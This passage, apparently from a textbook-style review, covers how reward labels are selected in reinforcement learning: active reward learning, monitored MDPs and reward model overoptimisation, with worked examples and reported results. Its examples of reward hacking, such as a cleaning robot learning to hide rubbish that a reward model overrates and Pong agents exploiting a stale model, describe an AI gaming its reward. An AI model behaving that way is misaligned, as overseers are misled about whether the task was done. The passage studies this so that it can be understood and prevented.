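Suppose two cleaning policies both vacuum for 50 steps, then one empties bins for 10 steps while the other wipes desks for 10. The reward model's errors are independent across activities, with standard deviations of 0.3 for vacuuming, 0.2 for emptying bins and 0.1 for wiping desks. The variance of the difference in return is then 10² × 0.2² + 10² × 0.1² = 5. Learning the exact reward for emptying bins would reduce this variance by 4, and learning it for wiping desks would reduce it by 1. Learning the reward for vacuuming would not reduce it at all, even though that reward is the most uncertain, because both policies vacuum for the same number of steps and the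 error cancels.

### Comparing candidate policies

In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (2015), Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues proposed an early method that uses the policy to choose which episodes to label. It requests numerical ratings of whole episodes, choosing the episode whose rating would change the current policy most. According to Lindner and colleagues, this takes a lot of computation because the method has to update the policy for every rating it might receive. The rating that changes the policy most also doesn't always improve it most.

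Information-directed reward learning (IDRL), the method of Lindner and colleagues, repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions that are plausible given the labels so far, and train a candidate policy on each.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Request the label that should reduce this uncertainty most.
4. Refit the reward model.

In the cleaning example, IDRL would request a label for emptying bins. It compares returns instead of trying to identify the best policy, because it hardly matters which of two policies is better when their returns are almost the same.

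Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of behaviour. The table gives the regret after 20 ratings, averaged over 30 runs.

| Selection rule | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most uncertain clip | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated for every rating | 2.4 | 2.2 |
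| IDRL, candidates updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Uncertainty sampling did no better than uniform sampling, because both spread their requests over the whole corridor. IDRL started with clips near the robot's starting position and moved on as the policy learned to travel further. Its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way may generalise less well to other environments, because the labels cover only what matters for the policies in the original environment.

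IDRL also needs much more computation. A run with the swimmer took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. In a larger test, Lindner and colleagues used a neural network and 1,400 comparisons between clips on eight standard control tasks. IDRL learned faster on average, but on a few tasks, including halfcheetah, it did worse than uniform sampling.

### Selecting rewards without a reward model

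*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the problem called reinforcement learning from limited feedback (RLLF). The method starts with a log without rewards and can request them in only a limited number of states. All other states get a reward of zero, or the lowest possible reward, as in UDS. The method doesn't fit a reward model to the individual rewards it receives.

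When unlabelled states get a fixed default reward, a label gives no information about other states, and it has an effect only if the state's true reward differs from the default. If the default is zero, labelling a state worth 0 has no effect, while labelling a state worth 1 trains the policy to reach it and labelling a state worth −10 trains the policy to avoid it. If the default is the lowest possible reward, labelling the −10 state changes nothing because the policy is already trained to avoid it.

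Chaudhari and colleagues compared three simple rules. *Visitation* sampling favours states that are common in the log, while *uniform* sampling gives each distinct state the same chance. *Guided* sampling starts out like visitation sampling, then increasingly favours states that lead directly to the state with the highest estimated value. The table gives average returns on four small tasks with 30 per cent of the states labelled. The last column gives the return from labelling the best set of states of that size.

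| Task | Visitation | Uniform | Guided | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.9 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 11.8 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 17.7 |
| Cliff walk | −463 | −1,275 | −370 | −84 |
| Two rooms | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

No selection rule was best on every task. Uniform sampling did worst on three tasks but was clearly best on the one with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that the other rules tend to miss states such as the doorway, which are rare in the log but essential to the task. On the cliff walk, a variant of visitation sampling reached −93, close to the best selection, by using the current policy's visits instead of the log's.

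Chaudhari and colleagues also searched for better selections using an evaluator that computes the true expected return of any trained policy. Trying every set of 25 states out of 50 would mean evaluating about 10¹⁴ policies. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the state that raises the return most, needed only 950 evaluations and came close to the best selection. But a project that could measure the true return of 950 policies would already have plenty of feedback, so the search is more useful for studying good selections than for saving labels.

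In tasks with predictable transitions, the best selections started with the goal and added states along the best path to it. When transitions were partly random, they also included nearby states from which the agent could get back to the path. The best selections included states with penalties early on, even when few labels were available.

### Labelling uncertain steps that lead to high value

Zhang and colleagues use the labels to fit a reward model with penalised predictions. Their method, Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction (SURE), chooses steps to label that are both uncertain and likely to lead to high-value parts of the log.

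#### Splitting the regret

For a linear task, they prove that with high probability the regret is at most

Γ + (2α/(1 − γ)) × √(average of σ² over the best policy's steps).

Γ is an offline error like the one in Hu and colleagues' bound, so choosing which data to label cannot reduce it. The other term limits how much the penalised scores can underestimate the best policy.

If the team knew the best policy, it could label whichever step would reduce this average most. Suppose each kind of step has its own feature, and the best policy vacuums on 80 per cent of its steps and empties bins on 20 per cent. There are 99 labels for vacuuming and none for emptying bins or hiding rubbish. The next label would reduce the average σ² by:

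- vacuuming: 0.8 × (1/100 − 1/101) = 0.00008
- emptying bins: 0.2 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.1
- hiding rubbish: 0 × (1 − 1/2) = 0

Uncertainty sampling gives emptying bins and hiding rubbish the same priority, because σ is 1 for both. The bound ranks emptying bins higher. If raw predictions are used as the scores, a label for hiding rubbish could also be useful, because the model might predict too high a reward for it.

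#### Estimating where a good policy would go

The best policy is unknown, so SURE estimates which steps lead towards high value. It uses *successor features*, which are the expected discounted sum of the features of a step and all the steps that follow it under the current policy. If each kind of step has its own feature, the successor features are expected discounted counts of each kind of step. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the robot opens the supply cupboard, takes out the mop and then mops once, the successor features of opening the cupboard are 1 for opening it, 0.9 for taking out the mop and 0.81 for mopping.

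SURE starts with a small number of uniformly sampled labels, 64 in the larger experiments, and then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the penalised reward model, score the log and train a policy on it.
2. Choose the steps in the log with the highest estimated long-run value as targets. The experiments used between 5 and 64 targets, depending on the task.
3. For each unlabelled step, multiply its successor features by the features of each target, add up the products, and average the totals over the targets. The result is large if the current policy tends to go from that step to steps like the targets.
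4. Convert these numbers into proportions that add up to 1, and mix them with the distribution of the unlabelled steps, which gets a weight of 10 per cent. The result, ρ, measures how reachable the targets are from each step.
5. Label the 64 steps with the highest scores, where the score is ρ × σ²/(1 + σ²).

Mixing in the log's distribution protects against poor early value estimates, which could otherwise concentrate all the labels in the wrong place. Because the two factors are multiplied, a step needs a high value on both to get a high score. The second factor is 0.5 for an unfamiliar step with σ = 1 and about 0.01 for a familiar step with σ = 0.1, so the familiar step needs a ρ about 50 times as large to get the same score.

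#### How many labels it saved

In a linear task with 48 states, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95 per cent of the return of a policy trained with every reward, while uniform sampling needed 132. Choosing labels with the exact formula for the reduction in average σ² takes more computation and also needed 12. The reward had only eight unknown weights, so a dozen well-chosen labels could nearly determine it. Every label count that Zhang and colleagues report for this experiment is 4 plus a power of two, so they probably tested only those numbers. In that case, uniform sampling may have needed anywhere from 69 to 132 labels.

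The next table shows the percentage of states that needed labels under each rule to reach the same 95 per cent level in larger tasks, averaged over 50 runs. In the two mazes, a point has to reach a goal. Zhang and colleagues adapted IDRL to work with a fixed log, and they adapted guided sampling to work with a reward model.

| Selection rule | Medium maze | Large maze | Halfcheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
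| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| IDRL | 0.32% | 0.64% | 6.18% |
| Reachability only | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Guided | 1.74% | 3.28% | 6.64% |
| Uniform | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

In the medium maze, whose log has about 2 million steps, SURE needed roughly 4,000 labels, compared with 45,000 for uniform sampling. Uncertainty sampling was little better than uniform sampling in the mazes but was the second-best rule on halfcheetah, where Zhang and colleagues think uncertainty about the reward was the main obstacle. SURE's advantage on halfcheetah also depends on the target return. To reach 80 per cent of the full return instead of 95, SURE needed labels for 0.30 per cent of the states, and uniform sampling needed them for 0.36 per cent.

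SURE also needed fewer labels than uniform sampling when CQL replaced IQL as the policy learner. In the medium maze, it reached 90 per cent of the full return with 0.16 per cent of the states labelled, compared with 2.00 per cent for uniform sampling.

All of these tasks were simulations that supplied the true reward for any step. A person might be unable to judge one isolated step out of millions, and would sometimes make mistakes. SURE also retrains the policy after every batch, about 60 times to collect 4,000 labels. In the large maze it used about 20 times as much computation as uniform sampling and needed a thirtieth of the labels to reach 90 per cent of the full return. The extra computation is worthwhile if labels come from laboratory tests, but perhaps not if they are cheap.

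The theory supports SURE less strongly than the experiments do. Zhang and colleagues prove that the label-dependent term shrinks at least as fast as 1/√B with B labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hu and colleagues' bound for labels of fixed coverage shrinks at the same rate, so better selection could improve the constants without changing the rate. Zhang and colleagues' proof also covers the exact formula with fixed weights on the steps, whereas SURE uses a simpler score and updates its weights in every round.

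### When the agent pays to see a reward

With a fixed log, the team pays for labels, and this expense does not reduce the policy's return. In Krueger and colleagues' version of the problem, each label request reduces the agent's return, so a request is worthwhile only if the improvement in later behaviour adds more return than the request subtracts.

In that setting, the agent can always see a reward by accepting a penalty. A *monitored Markov decision process* is more general, because whether the agent sees a reward can depend on its situation. For example, a supervisor may have gone home, or the agent may have to press a button to switch on a sensor.

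Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that waters plants. It gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one, and asking to see the reward for a step subtracts 0.2. An agent with a reward model soon stopped asking. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero never stopped, because it valued watering a dry plant at 0.8 if it asked and at 0 if it didn't. Mohammedalamen and Bowling also warn that a reward model can extrapolate wrongly to situations where the agent never sees a reward.

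If some rewards are never visible, the agent may be unable to find out which policy is best. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, assume the lowest possible reward for any action whose reward the agent has never seen. On its own, this assumption would discourage the agent from trying such actions, including those whose rewards it could see with some effort. Their algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes for finding unseen rewards and uses the others to collect as much reward as possible. It outperformed the best earlier algorithm on 43 of 48 small benchmark tasks and matched it on the other five. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of steps at which the agent does much worse than the best policy under this assumption. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of seeing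 a reward, so it is 20 times higher if that chance is 5 per cent instead of 100.

### Selected labels and payoff estimates

Labels chosen to improve a policy can badly distort an estimate of its average return. In the earlier example of 1,000 evenings, the predictions averaged 0.70, the right estimate was 0.59, and the largest errors, of 0.35, were on the evenings after a party. Suppose all 100 labels go to those evenings because a selection rule rates them the most uncertain. The simple correction then subtracts their average error and gives 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35 instead of 0.59.

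The rule uses only recorded information, so these labels are still missing at random. But reweighting can't correct the estimate, because the ordinary evenings had no chance of being labelled. Any rule that always labels the highest-scoring data has this problem, including IDRL and, after its initial random labels, SURE.

One solution is to reserve some labels for a random sample. If 20 of the 100 labels go to randomly chosen evenings and the errors have a variance of 0.09, as before, the standard error of the measured correction is √(0.09/20) = 0.067, compared with 0.030 for 100 random labels. The other 80 labels can go to the evenings where they help the policy most.

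Another solution is to make the selection partly random. If every evening has some chance of being labelled and the team records the chance it used each time, the reweighted estimate is right on average, though it is unstable if some of the chances are very small.

Fitting the reward model is less sensitive to selection. If the model can express the true reward and the selection rule uses only the model's inputs and earlier labels, a selected label is as informative about its step as a randomly chosen one. A model that can't express the true reward will fit best where the labels are concentrated. That may help training if they are concentrated on the behaviour of good policies, but the model's accuracy on its own labels is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest of the log.

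## When the policy in training produces the episodes

In online training, the reward model's scores influence which episodes it will have to score next. Training repeats a loop:

1. The current policy acts and produces a batch of episodes.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.
4. The changed policy produces the next batch.

If the reward model overrates some behaviour, each round of training makes that behaviour more common. The labelled episodes came from earlier versions of the policy, so they resemble the current policy's episodes less and less. The reward model's average error on the episodes it scores can therefore grow even if the reward model doesn't change.

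Suppose the cleaning robot does one of three things each evening. Vacuuming has a true return of 0.6, emptying bins 0.8 and hiding rubbish 0.2. The starting policy hides rubbish on only 1 per cent of evenings, and none of the labelled evenings include it. The reward model predicts the true returns for vacuuming and emptying bins but predicts 0.9 for hiding rubbish.

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from the starting policy is the *KL divergence*. To compute it, we divide each episode's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the logarithm of the result, and average over episodes the new policy produces. The divergence is 0 if the policies are the same. The table shows the robot at four points in training.

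| KL divergence | Vacuuming | Emptying bins | Hiding rubbish | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 70% | 7% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 1.9 | 0% | 59% | 41% | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 3.6 | 0% | 16% | 84% | 0.88 | 0.30 |

The true return rises at first because the model correctly scores emptying bins above vacuuming. It then falls as hiding rubbish becomes the robot's main behaviour, while the predicted return keeps rising. This pattern is called *overoptimisation*. The model's average error on the robot's evenings also grows, from 0.007 to 0.59.

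### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to label some of the current policy's episodes and refit the reward model. By the time the robot hides rubbish on 41 per cent of evenings, a random sample of 20 episodes would contain about eight examples of it. This remedy depends on an evaluator who is available throughout training, judges the new behaviour correctly and keeps up with changes in the policy.

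If new labels are unavailable, the team can refit the model to the old ones with different weights. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) weights each labelled answer by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. Refitting every few updates significantly improved on the baseline methods in summarisation and chat. The method requires both probabilities and, like any reweighting, can't help with behaviour that is missing from the labelled answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers during training. True reward rose faster as a result, but the method assumes that the old preferences still apply to the new answers.

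Another approach restricts the policy instead of changing the reward model. Developers subtract a penalty from the predicted reward to keep the policy near a *reference policy*, usually the starting one. The penalty is λ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The last three rows of the table show the policies that maximise the penalised reward for λ = 1/10, 1/30 and 1/50, and the largest λ gives the best true return. This approach relies on the reward model being accurate on what the reference policy often does. It also discourages rare good behaviour as much as rare bad behaviour. Any activity that goes from 1 per cent of evenings to all of them produces a divergence of log 100, or 4.6, whatever its true return.

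*Early stopping* ends training before the true return falls. The predicted return doesn't show when that will happen, so the team needs either true labels on some current episodes or a curve measured in similar training runs.

A team can also mix true and predicted rewards during training. Suppose the evaluator judges a random fraction s of evenings, and those evenings get their true return. Hiding rubbish then earns 0.2s + 0.9(1 − s) on average, which is below the 0.8 for emptying bins once s exceeds 1/7. Judging 10 per cent of evenings therefore wouldn't stop the robot from learning to hide rubbish, but judging 20 per cent would, as long as the robot can't tell which evenings are judged. If the model's error were larger, the evaluator would have to judge a larger fraction of evenings.

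### Learning from comparisons of short clips

Christiano and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of a policy and a reward model learning together from human judgements. In their 2017 system, three processes run at the same time:

- The policy acts and trains on predicted rewards.
- A selection rule picks pairs of clips from the new episodes and sends them to a person, who says which is better.
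- The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

Each clip lasts one or two seconds. The person can also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them. If the person declines, the system discards the pair.

The reward model still predicts a reward for every step. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to S₁ and S₂, the model's probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

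exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

For example, sums of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. Fitting minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the person's choices. People sometimes choose the wrong clip even when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. This reduces the influence of a single mistake on the model. If S₁ is greater than S₂ by 10 and the person picks clip 2, the loss is 3 with this assumption and 10 without it.

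People found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. The team also fitted reward models to each clip's true total reward. On simulated robots, training on comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither type of label was consistently better. Comparing clips was also much more informative than comparing single frames. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a short one. The team therefore chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

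The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. People labelled less than 1 per cent of the agents' behaviour, but at three to five seconds per comparison, each task still took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues hid the true rewards from the agents and used those rewards to measure the results.

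On the robot tasks, the policies nearly matched those trained on true rewards. The Atari results varied more. With 3,300 comparisons generated from the true score, agents matched or came close to ordinary training on *BeamRider* and *Pong*, but not on *Breakout* or *Space Invaders*. On the driving game *Enduro*, human labels led to better play than the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car and so rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one. With human labels on *Q\*bert*, the agent failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The results with human labels are less certain than the others because each comes from a single run.

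In the usual version of hopper, the end of an episode can give an agent information about the task even without rewards. Christiano and colleagues replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, so a built-in tendency to keep episodes going can't explain their results.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes training a hopper to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function. The training used 900 comparisons between pairs of video clips, which took less than an hour of human time. There was no true reward to check the result against, so the evidence is a video of the robot repeatedly flipping and landing upright.

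#### What happened without fresh labels

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The resulting reward models captured only part of the true reward, and the policies performed poorly. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A reward model can't learn much about winning from early clips if the agent hardly ever wins.

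In the main experiments, the system requested comparison labels throughout training, but about half as often each time the number of steps doubled. This gave the policy a reasonable reward model from the start and left some labels for situations that the agent only reached later.

### How true reward rises and falls

The *Pong* experiment shows that a fixed reward model can fail, but not how much training it takes before that happens. Measuring this with people would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counted as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward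 models and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

They used two methods of optimisation. *Best-of-n sampling* writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, without changing the language model. Its KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO, in most runs without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

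- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly overoptimisation sets in. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt, and falls back to zero when d is 4. Halving β doubles the peak gain but moves the peak to d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt.

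#### Labels, model size and the penalty

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could gain more true reward before it fell. More labels also helped, although α and β changed less regularly with the number of labels than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data didn't change it.

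A larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between predicted and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score.

The KL penalty was less useful than the cleaning example suggests. It made training settle closer to the starting policy but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so it had the same effect as early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so the safe distance differs between the two methods.

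The fall in true reward also indicates that the reward models' errors were more than random noise. If the predicted reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high predictions would raise the true reward more slowly than the predicted reward, but would never lower it. With a variance of 1 for the true reward and 0.25 for the noise, each additional point of predicted reward would bring 0.8 points of true reward. Because the true reward fell, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the labelled ones. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the labelled data, but a heavily trained policy may write answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

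The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so it leaves out the problem that a human evaluator's labels can differ from what the evaluator wants.

### What later work confirms and changes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the curve in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, which isn't a human judgement either.

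Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

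where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning starts from the fact that the best of n normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels carry no information about the others. A limit of K on the divergence allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K answers. The smaller of the two limits applies.

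If p is 1 per cent, 3,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 4.1 and a gain of at most 2.9σ. A hundred times as many support a divergence of 8.7 and a gain of at most 4.2σ. Additional labels therefore have strongly diminishing returns and let the policy move only slightly further. The bound applies even to a method that uses the labels perfectly, so it explains why the true reward stops rising but not why it then falls.

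Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, adding prompts to increase the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The tests favoured √(log M) over log M only for the larger reward models, so they are stronger evidence that the score grows slowly than that it follows this exact formula.

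These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which pairs to label, so it doesn't cover Christiano and colleagues' loop, where the policy's training determines which clips a person sees.

The main prediction for repeated labelling still comes from Gao and colleagues. In their formula, refitting the reward model k times at equal intervals over a distance d adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the best gain without refitting is 1.4, at d = 2.7. Four rounds over the same distance would raise it to 3.2. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up to the total distance.

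*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated labelling in a simulated benchmark. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and the improvements became smaller, which roughly agrees with the formula. The choice of starting policy for each round also mattered. Returning to the original policy was reliable, though it limited what later rounds could achieve. Other starting policies often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

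### True rewards for some questions, predicted ones for the rest

Many language models now train on questions with answers that a program can check, which removes the need for a reward model wherever the answer is known. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemReward*, study the case where it is known for only a fifth of the questions. The labels are the correct answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and tests for programming problems. The method has two stages:

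1. The starting policy writes several solutions to each labelled question, and the known answers show which are right. A neural network learns to predict this from a graph that links each question to its solutions and to similar questions.
2. The policy trains with GRPO. Solutions to labelled questions get their true reward. For an unlabelled question, the method links it to the most similar labelled ones, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if the network's probability of success is above one half, and 0 otherwise.

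GRPO compares solutions to the same question, so the network has to distinguish right from wrong solutions within each question. If it only recognised easy questions, the policy would learn nothing from the network's rewards.

The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks for two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, over six runs. Every method had true rewards for the same 20 per cent of questions, except the one in the last row, which had them for all questions.

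| Rewards for the other 80 per cent of questions | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, questions left out | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| Language model fine-tuned to judge solutions | 63.3 | 75.7 |
| Vote of the most similar labelled questions | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| MemReward | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True rewards | 70.5 | 79.1 |

Training on only the labelled questions reaches 89 per cent of the fully labelled score with the smaller model and 96 per cent with the larger one. Luo and colleagues report that MemReward reaches 97 per cent with both. It closes 69 per cent of the remaining gap with the smaller model and 39 per cent with the larger. The fine-tuned judge, an ordinary reward model, closes very little of the gap. Raising the share of labelled questions to 70 per cent brought the larger model's score to 78.6.

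The labelled and unlabelled questions were random samples from the same datasets, which is the easiest case for generalisation. On three other datasets, which supplied none of the network's training labels, MemReward still came within 0.8 points of training on true rewards with the smaller model and within 0.2 points with the larger one.

#### How much the predicted rewards contributed

In another test, Luo and colleagues flipped some of the predicted rewards at random while training the smaller model. Flipping half of them lowered the average score by only 1.0 point, even though rewards flipped at that rate carry no information about which solutions are right. If the test started from the score in the table, the policy still scored about 67.1, 4.4 points more than it got without the unlabelled questions. Most of MemReward's advantage on this model may therefore come from something other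 than accurate rewards. Li and colleagues found the same difficulty with offline learning, where policies trained on useless rewards sometimes did well.

The score fell substantially when most of the rewards were wrong. Flipping 70 per cent of the rewards reduced it by 10 points, and flipping 90 per cent reduced it by 21.

Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to what the network learns from the graph, because other ways of extending the same labels did much worse with the 3-billion-parameter model. Spreading labels over the graph by a fixed rule raised the score by only 0.3 points, and rewarding solutions according to the policy's own confidence lowered it by 3.1. The coin-toss result comes from the smaller model, so their explanation may be right for the larger model but incomplete for the smaller one.

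The feedback loop did little harm here. The network stayed fixed for 410 training steps, and its accuracy on the policy's new solutions remained between 75 and 77 per cent. This stable average shows no sign of the collapse in the cleaning example, though the policy could still have exploited some errors. The true rewards on a fifth of the questions may have helped to prevent a collapse.

Related methods use labelled questions to decide when a model's own judgement is reliable. Yang and colleagues report that using 10 per cent of the labels gives results close to those from full labelling. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares features of right and wrong solutions to labelled questions and uses the difference to judge how reliable self-generated rewards are. It reports better results with 10 per cent of the labels than with all of them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also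 combines label-based and self-generated rewards, but chooses which questions to label.

### Software agents

A software agent's episode can be a long series of commands and edits that ends with a proposed change to a program. Tests can supply the reward. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a change earns 1 if it passes every test for the problem and 0 otherwise. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running the program as the main source of reward wherever this takes few resources. When the program can't be run, other signals, such as similarity to a known solution, can take the place of this reward, but the survey warns against treating them as evidence that the program is correct.

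Even a reward based on tests can be wrong about an episode. When *SWE-Master*'s agents ran out of time or space before submitting their work, they received a reward of 0. Running the tests on these unfinished episodes showed that about 24 per cent had already solved the problem. These incorrect rewards contributed to a decline in training reward and eventually to a collapse. The team then made the reward depend on why an episode had stopped.

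*SWE-RM* (2025) describes a reward model that scores an agent's episode without running any tests. It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Part of the motivation is that tests can't distinguish between failed attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards in the GRPO group are zero and the policy learns nothing from them, whereas a reward model can rank the failures. A policy trained with SWE-RM solved 3 percentage points more of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified than one trained on test results. The benchmark's tests, not the reward model, determined whether a problem counted as solved.

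The paper also points out that a reward model that is good at picking the best of several episodes may not be good for reinforcement learning. To pick the best episode, the model only has to give it the highest score. In training, the other scores matter too, because each one makes some behaviour more or less frequent.

### Robots and vision-language reward models

Often no program can check the result of a robot's actions, so researchers have turned to *vision-language models*, which take images and text as input. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapts one with 8 billion parameters to judge a robot's progress from a camera image and a description of the task. The team takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording of a successful or exemplary episode and labels them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 in the order they occur, so nobody has to label rewards by hand. The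 recordings come from 24 datasets of robots, people and simulations.

The resulting labels resemble the hand-drawn curves of Cabi and colleagues, but they are based on time instead of an annotator's judgement. Every later frame is labelled as closer to the goal, which is wrong if a robot pauses or has to retrace its steps. The model predicts the values of these labels poorly. Its average error is 0.30, while predicting 0.5 for every frame would give an average error of only 0.27 if the test frames are spread evenly over the 11 values. The model is better at ranking frames. In simulated episodes whose true state was known, its progress scores agreed well with the simulator's own signals.

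Wu and colleagues first used the scores online. They started with a policy trained by imitation and improved it with PPO on simulated tasks that the reward model had not seen. The model scored one image every ten steps, and the policy received that score until the next one. A training run of 768,000 steps therefore required scoring 76,800 images, which would take nearly eight hours if they were processed one at a time at about 0.36 seconds each. The simulator determined whether each attempt had succeeded.

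| Reward used for training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, starting policy | 55.6% |
| Same vision-language model without adaptation | 54.4% |
| RoboReward | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| Adapted progress model | 58.9% |
| Simulator's true reward | 60.7% |

RoboReward, Robometer and TOPReward are other recent vision-language reward models, and training with two of them left the policy worse than it started. The adapted model did best, but the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from one trained policy, so how much the results would vary across training runs is unknown. The adapted model's gain of 3.3 points is also about as large as the variation between evaluations of the starting policy.

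The reward model's scores agreed with the simulator better on episodes from the improved policy than on those from the starting policy, so there was no sign of overoptimisation. But training lasted only 30 rounds and changed the success rate very little, so this was a weak test of the feedback loop.

The team used the scores offline on two physical robots. For each of four tasks, they recorded 60 attempts by the starting policy and scored up to ten frames from each attempt. They discarded attempts with low scores, repeated those with high scores in the training data, and cut others off shortly after their highest score. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting data. The table shows how many of 60 new trials succeeded.

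| Task | Starting policy | Scores from unadapted model | Scores from adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Can onto cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull out tissue | 5 | 57 | 53 |

Scores from the adapted model improved all four policies, while scores from the unadapted model made two of them worse. A person could have judged 60 attempts per task without much effort, so this experiment is better evidence of the quality of the scores than of how many labels they could save. It also included only one round of scoring and training, so it did not test whether repeated rounds would reinforce behaviour that the reward model overrates.
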